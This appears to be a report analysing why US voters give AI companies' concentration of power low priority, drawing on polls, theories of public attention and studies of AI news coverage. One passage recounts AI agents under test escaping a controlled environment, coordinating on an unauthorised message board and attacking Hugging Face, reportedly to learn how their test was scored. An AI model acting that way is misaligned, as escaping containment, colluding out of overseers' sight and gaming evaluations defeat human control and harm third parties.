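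CBS also reports that most voters see AI doing more harm than good. Networks that share a survey can still publish different percentages for a question like this if they take the figures at different times on election night, because the numbers keep changing. Edwards-Levy (2025) explained in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that SSRS eventually weights its interviews to match the actual results, but the earliest figures haven't had this adjustment. If people who back the losing party are more hopeful about AI and the first interviews include too many of them, the share expecting harm will rise as SSRS corrects the sample.

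The answer choices a survey offers can make a much bigger difference. The polling firm Ipsos ran two national surveys a few weeks apart in the autumn of 2026. In September's survey, for Reuters, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said positive, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In October's, for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, The Pulse of NH reported, so almost everyone chose one or the other.

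The negative share is 18 points higher in the October survey, and the positive share is 31 points higher. The two questions differ in wording, and opinion may have moved a little between the surveys. But if most of the difference comes from pushing undecided people to choose, more of them chose "good" than "bad". The reported majority of Americans who expect harm from AI therefore includes many people who would have said they weren't sure if given the chance.

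### What "AI and data centres" covers

News reports differ on what the 56% were judging. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to "data centers", CBS to "AI data centers", and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, citing the news site Stateline, to "AI and data centers". A voter could call any of these crucial because their electricity bill had gone up, or because they thought AI companies were becoming more powerful than the government.

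People probably worry more about AI's effects on their daily lives, such as higher electricity bills, than about concentrated power. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked for reasons in their own words, people most often cited the environment (28%), followed by noise and other effects on quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%). The answer quoted to illustrate distrust asks for AI to be better regulated and "proven safe", but doesn't mention anyone's power.

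Some campaigners think opposition to data centres reflects wider concerns about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and "corruption" from "Big Tech oligarchs". He has an interest in saying so, but people whose first complaint is about water may well resent the company too. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can drive past, so they could easily attract complaints that have little to do with the buildings.

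The exit poll's question about corruption might also have captured worry about AI companies' power. Corruption usually means private interests buying public decisions, which is closer to concentrated power than a data centre is. Yet if about nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor, supporters of both parties must have done so, and they are very unlikely to have all had the same culprits in mind. Pew found that 63% of Democratic voters but only 7% of Republican voters considered investigations into Trump and his administration very important. The exit poll's data centre question could therefore overstate concern about AI companies while its corruption question hides some of it, and nothing published so far makes it possible to correct for either.

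### Rational ignorance

In the CBS poll from May, 78% of adults agreed that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. One reason so few people treat this as an emergency may be that the rest have never looked into it, and that doing so isn't worth the effort for them.

The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about politics in general in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a voter is deciding whether to study an issue before an election. Studying is worthwhile only if p × B > C, where p is the probability that her vote decides the result, B is what she gains if the better candidate wins, and C is the value of the time and effort she spends finding out who that is. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin later estimated p at about 1 in 60 million for the average American in the 2008 presidential election. Even if the right result were worth $100,000 to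 her, p × B would be less than a fifth of a cent, so an evening of study would not be worth her time.

Learning about AI takes a lot of effort, and many people plainly haven't done it. Most of Slingshot's respondents couldn't tell the companies apart. When Slingshot asked about Grok publishing sexualized images of women and children, 13% said they hadn't heard of it, although it was among the most widely condemned incidents involving an AI product.

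But Downs's reasoning applies equally to every issue. A voter has no more reason to read up on inflation than on AI, yet inflation ranks near the top of every list because she learns about it without trying. Tommy Carosone, another of the people AP interviewed, is reminded of it whenever his wife comes back from the grocery store. So rational ignorance explains the ranking of issues only if we also assume that people respond to whatever information reaches them without effort. That assumption does fit the pattern within AI. People who live near a data centre hear the noise and get the bill, but nobody is regularly told how much influence AI companies have gained.

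The argument has two other difficulties. First, ignorance doesn't keep people calm, since they often panic about things they know very little about. They also aren't ignoring AI altogether, since 69% of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Second, someone who votes at odds of 1 in 60 million presumably isn't doing it for her own expected gain. If she also counts the benefit to more than 300 million other people, B becomes so large that a few hours of reading might be worth it.

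### Resignation

People may instead understand the problem but believe that they can't do anything about it. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study communication, called this "digital resignation" in a 2019 article about personal data. In a survey of about 1,500 American adults that they had published with Michael Hennessy in 2015, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Draper and Turow thought that many people handed over their data because they had given up on controlling it, not because they considered it a fair trade for free services, as companies tended to say.

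They also argued that companies encourage this. When few people can understand a privacy policy, or a settings page changes little, users come to see resistance as a waste of time. AI executives could have a similar effect if they keep describing their technology as inevitable, although Draper and Turow didn't study that.

Resigned people and rationally ignorant people can look identical in a poll, since neither group will rank the issue highly. Learning the facts may alarm people who are ignorant of them, but it should have less effect on resigned people, who already know the facts and are waiting for a reason to think protest would work.

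There are weak signs of resignation about AI. When Slingshot asked people about the possibility that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, and a smaller share said the process had already gone too far to stop. Two thirds of adults told CBS in May that they doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. But Americans have similar doubts about the government's handling of most problems. In AP's December poll, 66% were slightly or not at all confident that the government would make progress on the important problems facing the country in 2026, up from 58% a year earlier. They still put health care at the top of the list of those problems.

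Resignation is also hard to reconcile with how people vote and answer polls. In November, voters approved nearly all the local limits on data centres that were on ballots. In September, 55% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. People might still be resigned about the companies' power in particular, because no ballot measure has offered them a say in who controls the most advanced systems. If so, their resignation would be much narrower than it was with personal data, where Draper and Turow found it in more than half of the people they surveyed.

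### Shifting baselines

A change can also escape notice because people get used to each stage of it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there, so no generation saw the whole decline.

The best measurements of the effect come from research on climate. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) examined more than two billion Twitter posts from across the United States to see when people commented on the weather. People commented a lot on an unusual temperature at first, but less each time it came back. The researchers estimated that people judged what weather was normal by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. Yet extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative even after they had stopped remarking on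 them. People may therefore talk less about a problem while still suffering from it.

Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether presenting slow change differently could make it easier to see. They told people about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of its winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly over the decades. Others saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. Both showed the same warming, but people who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change at about 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with about 6.6 for the temperature graph. Many people perceived a sudden change in the yes-or-no record, although the warming was gradual.

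Both studies are about climate, and we can only guess how far they apply to AI. The shift of power to AI companies resembles the temperature graph in some ways. It happens in steps that are unremarkable on their own, such as a chipmaker gaining a point of market share or a phone company adding an agent to its software. The frozen lake has no obvious equivalent, but it might be something like the first year in which a government could not have run its tax office without one particular AI company.

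AI has also changed much faster than the climate. If people's baseline for AI lagged by two to eight years, as it does for weather, many of them in 2026 would still be comparing the present with the time before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the change should look enormous. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from around the start of March 2026, 53% of voters thought AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. These voters are paying attention to the technology but may be overlooking who owns it.

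The lake chart raised people's estimate of the impact without showing them any more warming, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the higher rating was more accurate. Someone who wanted to alarm the public about AI companies could choose a yes-or-no measure because it can make the same change seem larger.

### Other problems may be worse

People may have compared AI with their other problems and sensibly decided that the others are worse. The explanations so far are all based on the assumption that people are missing something.

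Most voters don't report being harmed by AI, which may keep their concern from becoming a sense of crisis. In a January poll, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked* (2026), 53% of voters said AI hadn't made much difference to their lives, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them. By contrast, almost everyone buys food and most people expect to need a doctor. The harm from a small group controlling advanced AI is mostly in the future, if it comes at all, and even Hadshar's warning is about systems that don't exist yet.

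A person can also take a future danger seriously and still rank it eleventh. Voters who give the economy priority can still want the government to act on other issues, and Congress can pass an AI law and a health care law in the same year. The low ranking is a problem mainly if politicians act only on the top few issues, or if the public has to act while it still has leverage, as Hadshar believes. If Hadshar is right, people who wait until the harm is as visible as grocery prices will have waited too long. But the same could be said of any slow danger, and people can't treat all of them as emergencies.

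The weakness of this explanation is that we can't tell from the polls whether anyone has made the comparison. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, a third of adults said there was a "high risk" of human extinction due to AI. If they meant that literally, AI should be the most important issue in their lives. Yet a few weeks later only 23% of voters called AI or data centres crucial to their vote, and many of those had the environment or their bills in mind. Voters aren't the same group as adults, but some people evidently see a high risk of extinction and vote on something else. They may have given up hope, but it seems more likely that many of them agreed with an alarming statement without believing it the way they believe everyday facts, such as when their rent is due. If that is true of extinction, it is probably true of the companies' power as well, and the opinion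 held by 78% in the CBS poll would be shallower than it appears.

Each of the four explanations probably fits some people, and an experiment could show roughly how many. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups different things to read, then ask everyone an open question about the country's problems. If ignorance is the main cause, a plain account of what the companies control should lead more people to name that control as a problem. For people who are resigned, a credible plan for limiting it would have more effect than the facts alone. A comparison of the industry in 2020 and 2026 should have the most effect on people whose baseline has shifted. People who have already weighed the matter would hardly respond to any of these texts, and would rank AI higher only when prices fell or the war ended.

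### Sudden events

A slow change may need a sudden event to bring it to people's attention. The political scientist Thomas Birkland called such events "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and is one that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland also found that an event isn't enough by itself and has most effect when organised groups are ready to use it to argue for something they already wanted.

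Downs, who had earlier explained why voters stay ignorant, also gave a reason to expect their alarm to fade. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, he described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem for some time before a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving it quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged or bored, another issue takes its place, and the first one then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

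Downs thought this was most likely to happen to problems that hurt only a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and that aren't exciting in themselves. Concentrated corporate power fits all three descriptions fairly well. AI as a whole fits them less well, because half the public finds it personally useful and a third considers it a high risk to human survival, so people will probably stay interested in it.

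The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were the closest thing yet to a focusing event. In the best known of them, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging tens of thousands of messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

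The agents' attack meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it showed that much greater harm was possible than it caused. But the direct victim was a technology company that few voters had heard of, and the facts came out over six weeks. The attack also left nothing to film comparable to the dead seabirds that appear on the evening news after an oil spill.

The Reuters/Ipsos polls give some idea of the effect on opinion. The share of adults who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four-day poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since the polls first asked the question in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between them is 1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,277), or about 3.8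 points. The three-point rise is within that margin, and a change at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in eight even if opinion hadn't moved.

The timing is a bigger problem than the margin. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, so the August poll already measured opinion after the event. Between the two polls, the detailed reports came out, an Anthropic researcher who thought AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity publicly resigned, and the companies themselves called for a slowdown. Any of these could explain a real rise, if there was one. The series still rules out a very large shift during those weeks. Opinion of AI did not collapse in September, even though more than two thirds of the public had followed the news about the proposed slowdown.

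Congress was also unlikely to pass a law quickly, because the House of Representatives was in recess until November when the September poll came out. Downs's cycle suggests that public alarm does not last, though it is too early to say whether interest in the break-ins has begun to fade. The same poll found that 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite. In Downs's terms, these people have been alarmed, but nobody has yet told them what they would have to give up for safety.

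### Fear of accidents and fear of power

Even a much more dramatic break-in than the one at Hugging Face might do little to make people worry about who controls AI. The agents in that attack had escaped their makers' control, whereas the danger in a concentration of power comes from a small group whose systems do exactly as they are told. People frightened by escaped agents will want AI companies to control their systems more tightly, which does nothing to limit what the companies can do with those systems.

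After the break-ins, pollsters asked mostly about safety. In September, 73% of adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post covered a wider range of risks. Hacking ranked first, ahead of the loss of many jobs, which 65% considered a high risk, and well ahead of economic inequality, the listed risk closest to concentrated power. This order would make sense if events over the summer had made people fear accidents. But the poll didn't repeat an earlier one, so hacking might have ranked first in the spring too.

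In the October figures, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality. An event that makes people afraid of hacking can therefore unite the parties' supporters behind safety rules, while one that draws attention to the companies' wealth would probably divide them.

Losing control to AI itself is a separate fear, and for this one there is a poll from before the summer. At the start of March, 52% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans (58%) were among the most worried. By October, Republicans were the least likely group to see a high risk of extinction from AI, at 24% compared with 40% of Democrats. Takeover and extinction are different risks, so these figures don't prove that anyone changed their mind. If Republicans did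 become less worried, the break-ins can't be the reason, but President Trump's description of warnings about AI as a "hoax" might be.

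## Whom AI news quotes and which aspects it stresses

Few Americans know more about the Hugging Face attack than what journalists told them. A reporter covering it had to decide whom to call for comment and whether to treat it as a story about cybersecurity, OpenAI's carelessness, or how few companies run systems capable of such an attack. Reporters make choices like these with every piece of AI news, and other people have often made some of them already.

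### How an event becomes a story

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Its press office emails an announcement to technology reporters, perhaps a few days early on condition that they publish nothing before a set time, and offers an interview with an executive. One reporter has a few hours to write her story, and her competitors have the same email. She needs people to explain the model and say whether it matters, so she calls those likely to answer: the executive, a financial analyst, and a computer scientist she has quoted before. Then she chooses an angle, the main point of her first paragraph and headline. She can take "New model writes better code" straight from the announcement. "Company tightens its hold on the software business" might be just as true, but she would have to find the evidence herself before that night's deadline.

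A story based on a leak takes longer to report than one the company supplies, but the company doesn't choose the angle. When a former employee hands over internal documents, the reporter has to confirm that they are genuine, find a second source and ask the company to respond. This can take weeks and may produce nothing she can print.

News outlets can afford less of this work than they used to. J. Scott Brennen, who led an early study of British AI coverage, said in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that the media industry had been cutting specialist reporting, including on science and technology. A general reporter with several stories to file is more likely to rely on a company's announcement. AI companies benefit from British journalists' dependence on public relations material and agency copy, which Justin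 Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin documented in 2008, long before the AI boom.

### When criticism gets into the news

In a well-known 1990 article on the American press and government, the political scientist Lance Bennett argued that journalists "index" the views they report to the range they find among officials. Newspapers carry arguments on both sides of a war when senators disagree about it, but when senators agree, critics elsewhere mostly drop out of the news, however many there are. Bennett tested this on the New York Times' coverage of American funding for the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, and found that opposition in the coverage rose and fell with opposition in Congress. Journalists have sensible reasons for the habit, since officials are easy to reach and their disagreements help determine what will happen.

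Bennett was writing about governments. Applying his idea to AI means counting company executives among the officials, because executives decide much of what happens with the technology. If executives and government officials agree that the United States must build AI quickly to stay ahead of China, indexing predicts that news coverage will include little criticism of the companies' power, and that most of that criticism will come from people whom reporters present as dissenters.

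If executives and officials disagree, criticism in the news should increase, but mainly on the point that divides them. In the autumn of 2026, leading companies were calling for a slowdown while Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. Indexing predicts plenty of argument about safety and speed in those weeks, and much less about whether so few companies should control the technology, because the two sides weren't arguing about that. Senator Bernie Sanders had raised that question earlier in the year with a bill, the subject of *Sanders Introduces Bill to ‘Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs’ Via 50% Public Stake* (2026). Reporters could therefore quote an official on ownership, but one senator's bill is a weaker prompt for coverage than a quarrel between a president and an industry.

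A critic also needs standing, which *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) uses to mean having a voice in the news rather than only being talked about by others. If a story about a planned data centre quotes only the developer and the mayor, a family living beside the site has no standing, even if every paragraph mentions them. Powerful and well-known people get standing more easily, so when executives and officials agree, the people left to object tend to be those with the least of it. Even when executives and officials disagree, a reporter can quote both and write a story that looks balanced without calling the family.

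A critic with standing may still not get to decide what the story is about. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) uses Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". If two billionaires go to court over an AI company, a newspaper can print harsh criticism of both men and still treat the case only as a question of which of them should win. The concept of framing doesn't predict which frame will prevail, but combined with standing, it suggests that stories will stress products and markets where executives do most of the talking, and regulation where officials do, and that when these speakers fall out, their quarrel may become the frame.

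Unexpected events, such as a break-in, don't come with the schedule and list of speakers that an election or a parliamentary debate has. Zai and colleagues argue that journalists have more say in debates driven by such events, and they think the debate about AI has largely been "event-driven" in this way.

### Who speaks

The most often cited figures come from Britain in 2018, when Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream outlets. Industry products, announcements or initiatives prompted nearly 60% of the articles, with products ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

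The best-known figure from that study has been reported in two ways. In its announcement, the Reuters Institute said that 33% of *articles* were based on industry sources, while Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, wrote that 33% of the unique *sources* came from industry. These claims differ because one article can quote several people. Nielsen's version is probably right, since he helped write the study and its abstract describes industry as supplying a plurality of sources. Industry supplied almost twice as many sources as universities and six times as many as government, but about two thirds of all sources worked outside industry.

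The proportion was much higher in the New York Times. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) sampled the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in the industry and 3.5% in civil society organisations. Barakat, a researcher at a firm that studies the politics of technology, also noted that the paper called industry insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". In another article, tech leaders made their case while unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warned of harm.

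Barakat gives examples of this labelling but doesn't report how often it occurs or how many articles she sampled. A high share of industry voices also doesn't prove that the coverage was friendly, because a reporter investigating a company has to quote it.

Zai and colleagues used a stricter test of who speaks. They collected print articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland). Eleven trained coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who offered it, and 1,588 articles contained at least one. Journalists offered 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, other experts 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Interest groups and ordinary citizens hardly featured.

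Business people account for about 36% of the non-journalists and scientists for about 31%. The business share is close to the 2018 British figure for industry and roughly half of Barakat's. The New York Times may have relied on industry more than these eight papers did, or the arrival of ChatGPT in between may have focused coverage on a few firms. The counts also measure different things, because a person can be quoted without interpreting AI.

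In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Someone currently connected with a company or business appeared in 155 of the articles, a politician or government source in 35, and an activist in eight.

On all these counts, business people outnumber everyone but the journalists, while campaigners and politicians are scarce. The scarcity of politicians is a problem for Bennett's indexing theory. He expected reporters to follow debate among officials, but for most AI news in these years there seems to have been no such debate. The theory fits only if executives have taken the officials' place. Criticism of AI companies would then depend on disagreement among the people who run them, a much narrower group than Congress.

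### Hype or caution

For years, most researchers thought AI coverage was too favourable. Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen also cites a Canadian report that found "very few critical voices" in established media. Canadian outlets mostly treated AI as business news.

Nielsen reports that computer scientists and technologists in the private sector often have the opposite complaint, that coverage is relentlessly negative and dwells on "killer robots". He thinks the research as a whole supports this complaint less well than the first, though he grants that sensational stories exist. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, has criticised what she calls "AI panic". She argues that journalists give too much space to claims that AI may one day wipe out humanity, and so neglect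 discrimination, inequality and environmental damage happening now.

Vicsek and colleagues looked for hype in AI news and found little. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks and whether it used grandiose language. Few articles predicted a revolution, and more pointed out that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, as the New York Times did with IBM's Watson. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings, and 90% focused on the present.

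The researchers call this tone "cautious", which could be misleading because the coverage, though sober about what AI could do, presented it as useful on balance. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead depended heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. It stressed benefits in 58% of them, compared with 38% at the New York Times and 29% at the Washington Post. If each paper had counted equally, benefits would have led by only about 42% to 40%.

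Tone differed even more depending on whom the articles quoted. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion (including university researchers describing their own systems), 71% stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. More than half of the articles that cited former employees focused mainly on drawbacks, as did seven of the eight that cited activists.

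A reporter who already suspects a company of wrongdoing is more likely to look for its former employees, so a story's angle may determine its sources. Interviewing different people might still make coverage more critical, but some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

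Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, describe North American coverage of AI as gloomier than coverage elsewhere. They collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They then had two language models state each story's moral in a sentence and reduce it to keywords. The North American morals were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation.

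To test whether distrust of AI explains the more negative coverage in North America, Piper and Pearman compared the 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same search but weren't really about it. North American papers covered AI less negatively than other subjects. An article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for an article about something else. In the other regions, about 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative.

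North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to five points once the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was. They conclude that the extra caution mostly reflects a general habit of negativity. But the adjustment may also have removed some real concern about AI, because a story that warns people about AI will usually sound negative for that reason, and the same models judged both the tone and the moral of each article.

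João Magalhães and Rik Smit offer a different criticism of the press in a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but left open how it would turn out. Magalhães says this served Big Tech's interests, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology altogether. Even very negative coverage can make AI seem unavoidable. If readers accept that it is, this could add to the resignation that Draper and Turow described, although Magalhães and Smit did not study readers.

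### Why the counts disagree

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about coverage from nearly the same years, so the period studied can't fully explain the disagreement. They also didn't all ask the same question.

| Study | Coverage | Material | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–2022 | 1,588 articles | People, and separately software | Mostly favourable when people coded, more critical when software did |
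| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US papers, 2021–2022 | 208 articles | People | 46% mainly benefits, 37% mainly costs |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions, 2022–2024 | 8,924 articles about AI | Language models | 33% negative in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |

The coding method alone can change whether coverage appears to favour AI. Zai and colleagues had people read the articles in their collection, and also used software that sorts words into topics and scores each topic as positive, negative or neutral. The most common frame was progress, meaning AI's usefulness or danger in everyday life. Human coders found that most articles using this frame favoured AI, but the software scored most of them as not favouring it. The researchers attributed the difference to the software's poor handling of context. For instance, an article about a program that spots tumours early contains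 many grim words even though the news is good.

The software's count of who was speaking also differed from the human coders' count. It ranked politicians first, with 33% of voices, while the coders gave them 3%. The software counted names that were the subject of a sentence, so a president who signs a trade deal would count even if he offers no view of AI. It missed most journalists because they rarely name themselves in their own articles. Anyone who saw only the software's results would think that AI news is highly political.

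The human coders disagreed too, but less. Their agreement was about 0.7 for both frames and speakers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to trust a gap between 33% and 3%, but not high enough to put much weight on a difference of two or three percentage points.

Zai and colleagues found that politicians and business people were among the most enthusiastic speakers, but costs dominated in 63% of the American articles that cited a politician or government source. These findings are compatible because the first is based on what speakers said and the second on whole articles. A senator can praise AI's contribution to economic growth in an article about how it misjudges loan applicants, and would count as favourable on the first measure and as part of a critical article on the second.

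The choice of outlets matters at least as much. Zai and colleagues represented the United States with the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, and Britain with the Guardian and the Sun. They left out the New York Times and the Washington Post, the two papers that Vicsek and colleagues found more critical. News Corp owns three of the eight papers in Zai and colleagues' sample.

ChatGPT probably did change coverage, but these studies don't show how. The human-coded articles in the table were all published before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers August 2024 to July 2025 and finds that 18.3% of 20,581 headlines were positive and 5.1% negative. More than three quarters were neither. These figures are weak evidence of a return to optimism, because software scored the tone and a headline leaves out most of what an article says. "Chipmaker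 reports record quarter" would probably count as positive even if the article was about whether the chipmaker has become too powerful.

A more basic problem, according to Graves-Sandriman, is that researchers don't agree on what a frame is. Some publish lists of topics and call them frames, and others barely explain how they found theirs. She cites one study that found American news coverage grew more negative from 2009 to 2018, and a larger one that found British and American coverage grew more positive from 1980 to 2020. In her own sample of 240 British articles on generative AI from 2023, she found frames such as "Revolutionary" and "Human-Like", which other researchers could easily have classified as hype, progress or danger.

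### How often power is the subject

None of these researchers reports how often articles were mainly about who owns AI, AI companies' lobbying or their political influence. Several counted closely related subjects, but always grouped them with others.

Vicsek and colleagues come nearest to measuring how often the news covers AI companies' power. "Power, regulation and oversight concerns" appeared in 27% of their articles, compared with 53% for technical shortcomings and 25% for bias and inequality. But a passing mention was enough to count, and an article about the rules for facial recognition would qualify even if it never mentioned who owns the software. The share about the companies' power must therefore be below 27%, perhaps far below. The Washington Post raised these concerns more often than the New York Times did. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, which now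 seems remarkable and shows how outdated figures from before ChatGPT can be.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a much larger study of harms, used a language model to find 12,385 articles reporting at least one harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The model then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. In the United States, 37% of these articles reported socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31% malicious use and 20% safety failures. The socioeconomic and environmental category includes the centralisation of power, along with inequality, the decline of jobs and the electricity that data centres use. The paper gives only the totals for the seven categories, so readers again can't tell how many articles reported the centralisation of power.

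Even a separate figure for centralised power would have missed some complaints about it. Outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-biased were the least likely to report socioeconomic harm (26%) and the most likely to report malicious use (43%). Some of their articles accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda", or complained that chatbots preferred left-leaning news sources. Left-biased outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda. These are all fears about who controls a powerful technology, but the catalogue lists them under misuse or discrimination. The researchers also had to leave out paywalled articles, which probably include some of the most detailed reporting on the companies.

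Research suggests that news coverage of generative AI gives politics less attention than other subjects. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) sorted the effects described in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal into cultural, social, economic and political ones, and found that the newspapers discussed social and economic effects most. The five main themes in headlines from 2024 and 2025 were AI and social change; health care and business; education and government; stocks and investment; and market forecasts. The prominent organisations were Nvidia, Google and OpenAI.

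Those themes could hide a good deal of news about concentrated power. Most readers who know that Nvidia dominates the AI chip market probably learned it from articles about its share price. According to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which covers 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024, a "techno-capitalist" frame was dominant around the world. Journalists using this frame can describe a company's growing dominance in detail while presenting it as a success. People who read business news might therefore know how large these companies have become without ever reading a discussion of whether their size is a problem.

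Products seem to get more attention than power, at least judging by the British articles from 2018. We can't say whether power gets more or less attention than jobs or safety. To find out, a researcher could have people read a random sample of recent articles and record the main subject of each, with separate codes for ownership, lobbying and political influence. The readers would also need to note whether each article treated a company's size as an achievement or a danger.

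### Coverage in 2026

None of these studies includes articles published after July 2025, so they miss the break-ins, the companies' call for a slowdown and the midterm campaign. We have little besides individual critics' impressions of how the press covered that period.

The break-ins would be a good way to test the idea that journalists have more say when events are unplanned. Journalists could decide for themselves how serious the attack was, but they depended on OpenAI, Hugging Face and a few outside investigators such as METR for the facts. Those investigators were asking what the agents had done and why, so a reporter who wanted to ask why one company was in a position to run such a test would have needed other sources.

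In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk contended that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves. In a June 2026 op-ed for Truthout, a left-wing news site, Andy Lee Roth argued that the corporate media had covered the case as a contest between elites. He wrote that reporters said the case would "shape the future" but never asked whose futures were at stake.

This is what indexing predicts when the people who run AI companies are in conflict. The public hears serious accusations against powerful men, but the accuser is a rival who owns an AI company himself. Roth was writing as a critic, however, and didn't count articles. A researcher could check his claim fairly easily by collecting the coverage of the trial and counting how many reporters quoted someone who wanted neither man in charge.

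## Who owns, funds and carries the news about AI

Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI, owns X, where people followed and argued about the case. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post. OpenAI bought a talk show in April 2026, and AI companies pay newspapers to use their articles. Any of these ties could lead journalists to go easier on the industry, but the ties alone don't show that they do.

### The price of silence

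"Media capture" means control or influence over news outlets by the people those outlets should scrutinise. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) presents a simple model of how a government could capture outlets without censorship, by paying them to keep quiet.

In their model, a politician in office is either good or bad. Voters can't tell which before the next election, because the results of some policies take years to appear. If she is bad, the news outlets find proof of it with probability q. They all find the same proof, and they can't invent any. The politician knows what they have found and privately offers each outlet a payment to suppress it. Each outlet accepts or refuses, and then people vote based on what has been published.

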